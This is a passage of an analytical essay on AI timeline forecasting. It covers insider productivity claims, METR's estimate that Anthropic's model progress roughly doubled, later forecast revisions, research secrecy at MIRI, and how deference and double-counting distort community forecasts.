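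Executives' forecasts are the most visible signal. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an outside group, assessed that prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise one, with earlier milestones that people could check. It then worked out for itself what would have to happen by 2027 for the prediction to be likely, and concluded that it probably wouldn't come true.

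Companies also publish figures about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Readers who came across the number elsewhere may have missed that caveat.

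Productivity figures from AI companies sometimes spread together with caveats about them. On LessWrong, wunan quoted a thread by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk about a system card, the document a company publishes to describe its tests of a new model. Staff who used the model heavily had reported that it multiplied their productivity by a median of about two and a mean of more than three. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, but pointed out that if they were right, even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress. One commenter in the same discussion didn't believe the figures.

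Former employees can argue at greater length. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both left OpenAI before they published their best-known forecasts. But former employees' inside knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave, and a resignation is an ambiguous signal. Someone might resign because they expect AGI within two years, or because they expect it in ten and distrust the people building it.

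Private conversation is the hardest channel to study because it leaves no record. It may also be one of the most important, because company staff share houses and friends with outside researchers. Mowshowitz writes that people with inside information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short. Outsiders heard these claims but had to decide how much to believe them.

### Reasons to discount insiders, and replies

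AI companies profit if investors believe that their products will soon transform the economy. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures on coding were self-reported and unaudited, and came out days after the company filed to go public.

Companies also have reasons to play down their progress. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and announcing that AI research is accelerating out of control invites regulation. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR later calculated that one indicator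 in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public had therefore received the less dramatic account. The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His call could have been salesmanship, since a warning about a product's power can also advertise it, but a company that only wanted to impress investors would have published the higher number.

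Selection is another reason for caution. People who expect AGI soon have more reason than doubters to join a company trying to build it, and to stay there. At Anthropic, 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That figure partly reflects what they have seen at work and partly who applied for the job, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

Selection can explain why staff started with short timelines, but not why outsiders change their minds when they look at the same data. METR's assessment was a partial test of this explanation, because METR's staff are outside the companies but belong to the safety community. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, but after eleven weeks most of them concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

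Insiders can also honestly misjudge their own productivity. A METR study found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Later, in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

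Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much a forecast can depend on such figures. Redwood took a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would value its AI as much as having technical staff who, without AI, could work four hours for every hour that passed and not tire. Redwood thought such a gain very unlikely, but would have radically shortened its timelines if convinced of it. A forecaster could therefore know exactly what insiders believed and still have long timelines, by discounting their self-reports. But if people overestimate their gains by a similar factor each time, the trend in their reports is still informative, even though the figures are too high.

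Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to assess employees' predictions. If an employee says "I can't tell you why, but it will be soon," a listener can only defer to the employee or ignore the prediction. Companies can choose to release only the results that suit them. But a company that had really found a way to speed up its research would want to hide it from competitors, so secrecy is not evidence that a company is exaggerating.

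### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment was meant to overcome these problems by letting outsiders see the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how it worked. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

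For its main measurement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
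|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data don't clearly favour 1.9 over considerably lower or higher figures.

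METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The main analysis may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make the improvement since then look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case part of the acceleration was a return to normal.

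The overall judgement rested on more than benchmarks, and not every member of the team agreed with it. It concerned well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR was uncertain how far gains on these tasks carry over to more open-ended work.

METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased training computation faster than before, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI was mostly helping people do research and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

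Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and told METR that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions. METR could reveal where a redaction mattered, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

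Mowshowitz thinks METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make in the public report. That may be right, but METR, which saw the redacted evidence, warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so assuming it is decisive goes further than METR did.

There were other reasons for caution. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

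METR nonetheless contradicted its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

The news spread quickly but lost some detail. According to the summary of a story by AP (2026) on 5 November, Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omitted that this applied only to well-specified tasks. An account that appeared the next day probably influenced forecasters more.

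In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She argued that if AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

As in the *AI 2027* scenario, if algorithms had supplied half of the earlier gains, they would need to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace without faster growth in training computation. If they had supplied two thirds, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

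Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

Pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment computation)

If computation for experiments stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimated that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers tenfold, as though each of them had ten days for every day that passed. If that speed-up keeps growing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

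Cotra found that her estimate matched staff's own reports surprisingly well. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic employees had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence, and Cotra considered her own figure very uncertain, so the match gives only modest support to either number.

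### The AI Futures Project's revision

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. They said the report was the biggest single reason they changed their view. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Lifland's August median for the less demanding Automated Coder had been January 2030, so his date for an SAR moved at least two years earlier in under three months. The group also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

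They estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI increased it by about 72%, which matches their estimate. A speed-up of that size put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's August model, which was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

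The group tried several ways of turning the new information into a date:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
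| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

To get the last date, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

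Filtering runs this way is reasonable if the model's structure is sound, but that structure becomes suspect when an event with a modeled probability below 4% happens. The group kept only the matching runs, so it relied on futures that were improbable under the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had failed, but called that analysis highly preliminary. They had published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there might be errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

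The general agreement among the methods is also less reassuring than it appears, because most of them start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or staff self-reports. If Anthropic's pace were closer to 1.4 times its old rate, several of the dates would move later. Benjamin Todd's forecast has the same limitation because it uses much the same calculation as the third row. He extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

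Cotra thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for comments on her essay, which appeared four days before the AI Futures Project's update. They had evidently discussed the report and how to model it. That doesn't mean they copied each other's dates, but Cotra's conclusions and the project's new forecasts do not count as two independent readings of the evidence.

### Christiano, Patel and a sceptic

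Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave three days of talks that month and was interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz presents both men's new views as part of the response to METR's report, and the two had spoken to each other at length. Their agreement therefore adds little support to METR's estimate, although each may have had other reasons for his date.

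Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), published on 22 November, argues that people were revising their views too quickly. METR studied progress towards automating AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this could happen soon, but doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly outdo experts in every other field. It might first need data from those fields that is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about the step from AI research to other fields, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds about superintelligence.

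This objection does not bear on the forecast of an SAR in 2027, but Tadepalli's other argument does. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation, but Tadepalli thinks that computation used for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. In Cotra's formula, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much labour if experiment computation stays on its old trend, but only about three times as much if it is twice what the trend implied. In the second case, AI would be contributing less, and further acceleration would depend more on how fast Anthropic could add chips.

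### Should anyone have been surprised?

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his view after the report, because he had made major ones earlier. He asked his readers whether they had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them. About six weeks before the report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought large updates in November were probably wise, but showed that people had made a mistake earlier.

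He has a point that someone who can guess what a report will find should hold that view before it appears. But outsiders had good reasons to discount the companies' statements, which came from interested parties and relied partly on surveys that METR had criticised. When people who had not expected much acceleration examined the internal data and largely agreed with the company, their agreement was new evidence, even though the number was familiar.

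How much the system card should have changed each forecaster's view depends on what that forecaster believed the week before. The AI Futures Project's figure of less than 4% dates from August, before the card was released. But the group published no new forecast in the six weeks between the card and METR's report.

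## Secrecy and open discussion of timelines

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it could have helped competitors. Some independent researchers keep their reasoning private for a similar reason. They may announce a date without explaining it, or doubt that AGI is near and say nothing. Either way, other people have less information when they form their own timelines.

### Why researchers keep quiet

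In 2023 the researcher Kaj Sotala asked on LessWrong how to discuss reasons AGI might not be near. Sotala thought AGI would need some abilities that nobody seemed to be making progress on. But describing them clearly enough to convince readers might also show developers what to work on next. Staying silent could also do harm. If the community wrongly believed that AGI was imminent, people would suffer needless anxiety, fail to save money, neglect slow foundational research, and lose credibility when the predicted advances didn't arrive.

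Several people thought Sotala was overestimating the danger. One argued that researchers are hard to divert from their favourite ideas, and often know what the obstacle is but not how to overcome it. Another had talked to people at DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and suspected that they had already considered anything Sotala might suggest. Some weaknesses were already publicly known. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes an interview in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that if language models disappointed economically, unreliability would be the reason.

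Around 2023, Seth Herd, who writes about AI agents on LessWrong, wrote that language models would become more capable if they could remember and learn from experience. He wasn't sure how hard to push the point because he feared encouraging the work. By April 2025 many developers were openly pursuing it, and OpenAI had given ChatGPT memory of a user's past chats. Herd's restraint didn't prevent this, though nobody can tell whether it delayed it slightly.

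Even a forecast with no technical content might speed up a race if it persuades companies or governments that a rival is close to AGI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* (2023) quotes Nate Soares, who led the research institute MIRI for years, praising DeepMind for apparently toning down its publicity about AGI after 2016. He thought this had probably hurt DeepMind's competitive position.

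Employees of AI companies often have less choice because they have agreed to keep their employer's information confidential. Other people don't think they have time to explain. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel "We can't be standing around writing."

### MIRI's closed research

In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most results inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered research in general, not just timelines. Nate Soares (2018) explained the reasons for it at unusual length in *2018 Update*.

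MIRI was trying to understand concepts such as optimisation well enough that developers could aim a powerful AI at a chosen task. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether the same insights would also make AI more powerful. He said MIRI's work might turn out to resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number, which makes a calculation's errors visible but doesn't speed it up, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

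Soares also reported that researchers, including himself, shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less feedback, and would give donors less to judge it by.

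Short timelines weaken part of this argument. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories were less likely to influence AI development in time to do harm. Many of his colleagues found short timelines at least plausible, but they disagreed among themselves, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* is only partly right to attribute the policy to concern about short timelines. MIRI's sense of urgency did make it reluctant to spend time on writing, but the danger from publishing was greater if AGI was far away.

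The secrecy extended to colleagues. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled being told not to ask other staff what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. An executive was supposed to connect people whose projects overlapped. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* also quotes someone involved in MIRI's research who thought the organization had been "overly cautious". This person said MIRI had feared, on too little evidence, that its way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI.

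### Taylor's accusation

In a 2019 essay about what she called the AI timelines scam, Taylor described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that revealing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor also reported that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, in case thinking them through sped up AI.

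Taylor didn't think most people were consciously lying. She argued that incentives, including money, push forecasts earlier, often without the forecasters noticing. The founder of the Human Brain Project, for example, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Many people considered it a failure by 2013.

Another reason for secrecy is the worry that announcing imminent AI can start a race between rivals. In 1982 Japan began Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. Alarmed American companies formed a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme of its own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government funding. The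 episode suggests that even a mistaken announcement can start a race.

Taylor also thought AI researchers discouraged criticism. When Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, pointed out its limits, some researchers replied that these were well known and asked for his solutions. If only people with a plan for building AGI may criticise existing plans, the public will mostly hear from people who think they know how to build it. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor quoted, replied that she had taken him slightly out of context. He was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus.

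Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam. He added that most people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, which don't sell AI. Another reader replied that non-profits and universities benefit too, because people seek their advice when a technology seems dangerous. A third reader thought that AI researchers leaned towards long timelines, because many remembered earlier periods when hype collapsed and funding disappeared.

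People on every side had incentives, so knowing who benefits from a forecast doesn't show whether it is right. Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that its importance was underrated. That doesn't show the secrecy was justified, because outsiders in 2019 had no way to tell whether the hidden arguments were good.

### What open argument can correct

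In December 2024 Sotala complained that many people with very short timelines gave no argument beyond intuition or the opinions of people at AI companies, and asked for the strongest arguments. One forecaster, who had for several years predicted AGI in about 2027, admitted to withholding some of the details.

The reasoning this forecaster did share shows why disclosure helps. The forecaster said that Cotra's report had greatly overestimated the brain's computing power, and gave about 10¹⁵ operations per second as a better figure. When a reader pointed out that this was Cotra's own median, the forecaster clarified that the disagreement was about how she got from the brain's computing power to the cost of training an AI. Readers could correct this argument within a few comments, but not the reasons the forecaster kept private.

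Sotala eventually published some reasons for doubt in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), which described several AI models failing at a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three grid. The models made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, although Claude could write a program that found the 15-move solution if Sotala first asked about the problem in general terms. Sotala took this as evidence that the models couldn't apply what they knew to new situations, and was about 70% confident that training models to reason at length wouldn't change this. That confidence fell to 30% at most after discussion in the comments, which might not have happened if Sotala had kept the argument private.

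Governments also need to know how seriously to take a warning. *We're Not Ready* (2023) puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, and notes that building adequate information security alone could take years. Officials who wait for proof may therefore start too late. But if the reasons for a forecast are secret, officials can only judge it by the forecaster's reputation, and they will hear from reputable people who disagree.

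### Which way secrecy tilts the debate

Withholding arguments can mislead even careful readers. Suppose there are five independent arguments for short timelines and five for long ones, and each doubles the odds in its favour. A reader who starts at even odds and hears all ten will end at even odds. If researchers withhold three of the arguments for long timelines as too dangerous, the reader hears five arguments against two, and the odds of short timelines rise to eight to one, or about 89%. If researchers instead withhold three of the arguments for short timelines, the reader ends up with a probability of about 11% for short timelines.

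One of Taylor's critics worried about the second case and imagined Alice, who knows how terrorists could use biological weapons but doesn't want to discuss it. Someone else then writes that such weapons are too hard to use to be worth defending against. Alice won't reply with instructions for killing thousands of people, so the argument goes unanswered. In the same way, a sceptic can publish reasons to doubt short timelines while people with technical reasons to believe in them stay silent.

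Sotala's hesitation in 2023 would have had the opposite effect. In *What are the main arguments against AGI*, a LessWrong reader noticed little discussion of the case against AGI and asked whether the arguments were too weak. If some people were withholding their best arguments, readers could easily have wrongly concluded that the case was weak.

The same dangerous information about what AI still lacks can also support either longer or shorter timelines. Sotala saw missing abilities as a reason to expect AGI later, because new insights are hard to predict. The forecaster who expected AGI in about 2027 also thought current algorithms were inadequate, but believed neuroscience already hinted at better ones. Both had reason to be careful about naming what was missing.

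Nobody has measured which kind of withholding is more common. But people with secret reasons for short timelines often still say when they expect advanced AI, while someone in Sotala's position may not mention their doubts. A reader who counts stated opinions may therefore think researchers expect it sooner than they do, even if researchers withhold equally many arguments on both sides. Researchers also withhold their best arguments first, because a mistaken list of what AI lacks would not help anyone build it.

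One reply to Sotala's 2023 question argued that researchers should tell the public AGI is near unless they have extremely strong evidence against it, because the public can take in only one simple idea. Others answered that false certainty would put off the people who most need convincing, and that Sotala had asked about discussion within the community, where accuracy matters more. The commenter agreed that they had misread the question.

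### Partial disclosure

A forecaster can publish a probability distribution without the technical reasoning behind it. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, one person suggested that forecasters also state how much of the forecast rests on undisclosed arguments. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 but say that public evidence alone would justify 35%. Readers who distrust the undisclosed arguments could then use the lower figure, and everyone could check the forecast later.

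A conclusion can reveal information even when the reasoning behind it is withheld. Another commenter recalled that the United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, although the figures didn't add up. The Soviet Union assumed the Shuttle had a secret use and built a copy. It had no such use, but if it had, Soviet engineers might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. This risk is smaller for AGI forecasts now because so many people publish them that developers learn very little from one more date.

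Researchers can also argue in general terms. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* points out that many new AI researchers work on similar ideas, and that adding people barely speeds up work in which each step depends on the last. Readers can assess that argument for longer timelines without learning what AI lacks. Several people advised Sotala to also share the details privately with a few trusted alignment researchers. That might improve those researchers' decisions, but everyone else would have to trust their judgment without seeing the details, much as outsiders did while Cotra's draft circulated among her colleagues.

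A bet can show that someone is serious about a secret argument, but it doesn't show whether their confidence is justified, and it is settled too late to guide decisions made in the meantime. The forecaster who expected AGI in about 2027 made such a bet with a sceptic, who staked 600 "reputation points" against 200 that the forecast for 2026 to 2028 would be wrong. They avoided money partly because the sceptic feared that AGI arriving soon would probably kill them both, so the loser might never have to pay.

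Outsiders who inspect the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, can test the reasons themselves. One participant in the 2019 discussion doubted that everybody could trust the same judge, but thought two people who disagree could look for a third whom they both trust. By that standard, a sceptic of short timelines should help choose the inspectors. METR's staff belong to the safety community, so their report may be less persuasive to people who think the whole community is biased.

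Some decisions don't require people to agree on a date. *We're Not Ready* favours proposals that make sense even to people with longer timelines. *Enough about AI timelines*, written by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most revisions to forecasts shouldn't affect anyone with a robust plan. But someone choosing between a five-year research project and one that could finish in six months needs a date, and will want to know the reasons for it.

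Most of the evidence described so far, including METR's graph and estimates of spending on computing power, does little to help developers build AGI, so the case for publishing it is strong. It is harder to decide whether to publish a specific idea for a better algorithm. One reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* recommends keeping such an idea private until someone else publishes it, if developers would have to discover it anyway to build AGI. By the time Herd felt free to discuss memory openly, developers were already working on it, so his argument could no longer give much warning.

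## Deference, peer influence and selection

When researchers keep their reasons private, other people can only decide whether to trust them. But people often defer even when the reasons are public, because checking them takes time. For example, few of the people influenced by Cotra's long report on computing power seem to have read all of it.

Deferring to others can make a person's view more accurate, especially if they choose someone with a good record. But it can mislead a community if its members lose track of how few independent assessments their agreement is based on. Several critics think this has happened with short timelines. The only directly relevant figures come from one survey and one informal poll, and the rest of the evidence is people's memories and impressions.

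### The same ten people

By October 2022 it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines. Clarke rarely heard anyone explain how they had arrived at their number, and suspected that few of those who answered had assessed the question themselves. If so, people were treating each other's answers as independent when everything they knew came from the same small group, which Clarke guessed was about ten people.

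Clarke worried that the community would think it had more or less settled the question because it kept hearing the same views. Friends who talked mostly to each other might also converge on a date without good reason. That isn't always bad, since it is useful for different groups to plan for different dates. But people can avoid checking whether they defer well if they never mention that they are deferring.

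Clarke's remedy was for people to say where their views came from. Someone might say that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions. Clarke also thought it was fine to have no view and no idea whom to trust.

Evan Gaensbauer, who had traced the 2018 rumour back to Hassabis, reported that he had spent the past year asking people, mostly online, whom they relied on, and that they didn't answer. Another commenter pointed out that technical arguments also reach people through filters. These include whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments and how the listener came to be talking to that speaker.

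### Counting one source five times

An invented example shows how much double-counting can matter. Maya thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, or odds of 1 to 4. A forecaster then publishes an analysis good enough to triple those odds. If Maya reads it, her odds should become 3 to 4, or 43%.

Suppose that she hears about it from five friends instead. Each says that AGI by 2030 now looks likely, and she assumes that each has worked this out alone. She therefore triples her odds five times:

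(1/4) × 3⁵ = 243/4, or about 98%

| Friends she counts as independent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

Her mistake also makes her harder to persuade. If new evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were, someone who counted the analysis once goes back to 20%, while Maya only falls to 95%. This is why Clarke feared that timelines would be too resilient as well as wrong.

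In practice, friends seldom just repeat one source. If each of Maya's friends had checked the analysis and found a little evidence of their own, enough to raise the odds by a fifth, the right probability would be about 65%. To work that out, she would need to know how much checking each friend had done.

A commenter on Clarke's post proposed studying how people respond to others' forecasts by asking them for a probability, showing them someone else's, and asking again. For people with no other evidence, the commenter suggested comparing the second answer with the result of multiplying their original odds by the other person's. Under this rule, a friend who gives 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, would triple Maya's odds. Clarke asked people only whom they deferred to, so the survey can't show how far anyone's forecast moved.

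### Whom people named

Kokotajlo had suggested the survey to Clarke. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered it, listing the people or groups they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. They could also name themselves to show that they relied on their own independent impression.

The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving extra weight to first choices changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

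Some of these sources also overlapped. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in his own. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore have counted much of the same reasoning three times.

The results support part of Clarke's suspicion, since five people accounted for so many of the answers, but they also suggest more independent thought than Clarke's argument implied. One commenter was surprised by how many respondents relied on their own views and by the variety of other sources. The commenter also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, in which case deference was more concentrated than the results showed.

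Respondents may also have overstated their independence. People like to think they have their own view of a hard question, and anonymity doesn't correct for this if they sincerely believe they do. Another commenter suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to.

Anyone could take part, and the organisers doubted that the 91 respondents were typical even of forum users. The survey didn't measure how much weight people gave each source, so its results don't distinguish someone who simply adopted Cotra's number from someone who gave it slightly more weight than two others. It also didn't define how much checking makes a borrowed view independent.

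The survey doesn't show that deference produced today's short timelines. Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040, so anyone who adopted it then expected transformative AI in about 18 years. If they kept deferring to her, their timelines would have changed whenever she responded to new evidence. The timelines of people who defer can therefore reflect a forecaster's evidence as well as her mistakes.

### Trusting people closer to the work

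More detailed evidence comes from people who have described their own deference. One early account came after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI could improve very suddenly. He had long argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend on many companies building specialised components. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, and that AGI would need far more than a few such tools. They were mainly debating how fast AI's abilities could grow, not when AGI would arrive.

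A few months later, the LessWrong writer Raemon (2018), in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, listed Yudkowsky's essay among the reasons for adopting a much shorter timeline. In 2016 Raemon had thought AGI might be anywhere from 25 to 100 years away. By 2018 Raemon considered ten years plausible, twenty quite possible and thirty quite likely. Raemon admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of this change came from what smart, respected people seemed to think, and that those people might be caught in a runaway information cascade.

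One of them was Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and ran a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival. Raemon described how Critch would say something that sounded ridiculous, they would argue for an hour or two, and Raemon would come to think it made sense. After enough of these conversations, Raemon began giving Critch the benefit of the doubt. Such conversations are a better basis for trust than reputation alone, although they could have had the same effect if Critch were simply good at arguing.

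A commenter asked why timelines should be shorter than they had been two years earlier, when the most striking results dated from 2015 and early 2016. To the commenter, progress since then looked mostly incremental and was also consistent with a temporary boom. Raemon agreed to weaken the claim somewhat and admitted having fixated on AlphaGo. The commenter could challenge what Raemon had concluded from published results, but not the part of Raemon's view that rested on other people's opinions.

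About two years later, a colleague of Raemon's compared the community's behaviour to that of passengers at British railway stations. When a train is cancelled, only a few of fifty passengers can see the board that shows the new platform, but soon all of them are walking there. At other times the colleague had got off at an unfamiliar station, guessed the way out and found everyone following. The people at the back can't tell whether those in front know the way or are guessing. This worried the colleague because many of those at the front of the AI safety community were keeping their reasons for short timelines secret.

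In March 2026 the LessWrong essay *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* described a more extreme case. The writer's odds of forming a more accurate view than Kokotajlo or Cotra, two of the most popular names in the 2022 survey, had seemed very low. The writer had even considered, only half joking, rolling a die to pick a forecaster and planning a career around that forecaster's timeline.

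The author later decided that this was a mistake. Choosing an expert already takes judgement, since picking superforecasters gives priority to track records and picking the heads of AI companies gives priority to inside information. People who defer blindly also can't tell what new evidence means for their view, and an average of many forecasts is useful only if the forecasters think independently. The author still recommended deferring over working everything out from scratch, but carefully, and after learning enough about the arguments to understand why the experts disagree.

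### Arguments that came after the belief

TsviBT, who wrote *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, made a harsher charge in a LessWrong discussion around the start of 2025. TsviBT said that many people with short timelines can repeat good arguments for them, but learned those arguments only after they already held the belief.

One person replied that it is normal to be persuaded by other people's arguments. They said most of their views on timelines began with someone else's ideas, but they had thought about whether those ideas seemed true, and they believed most people did the same. By MichaelA's definition, a view formed that way is an independent impression.

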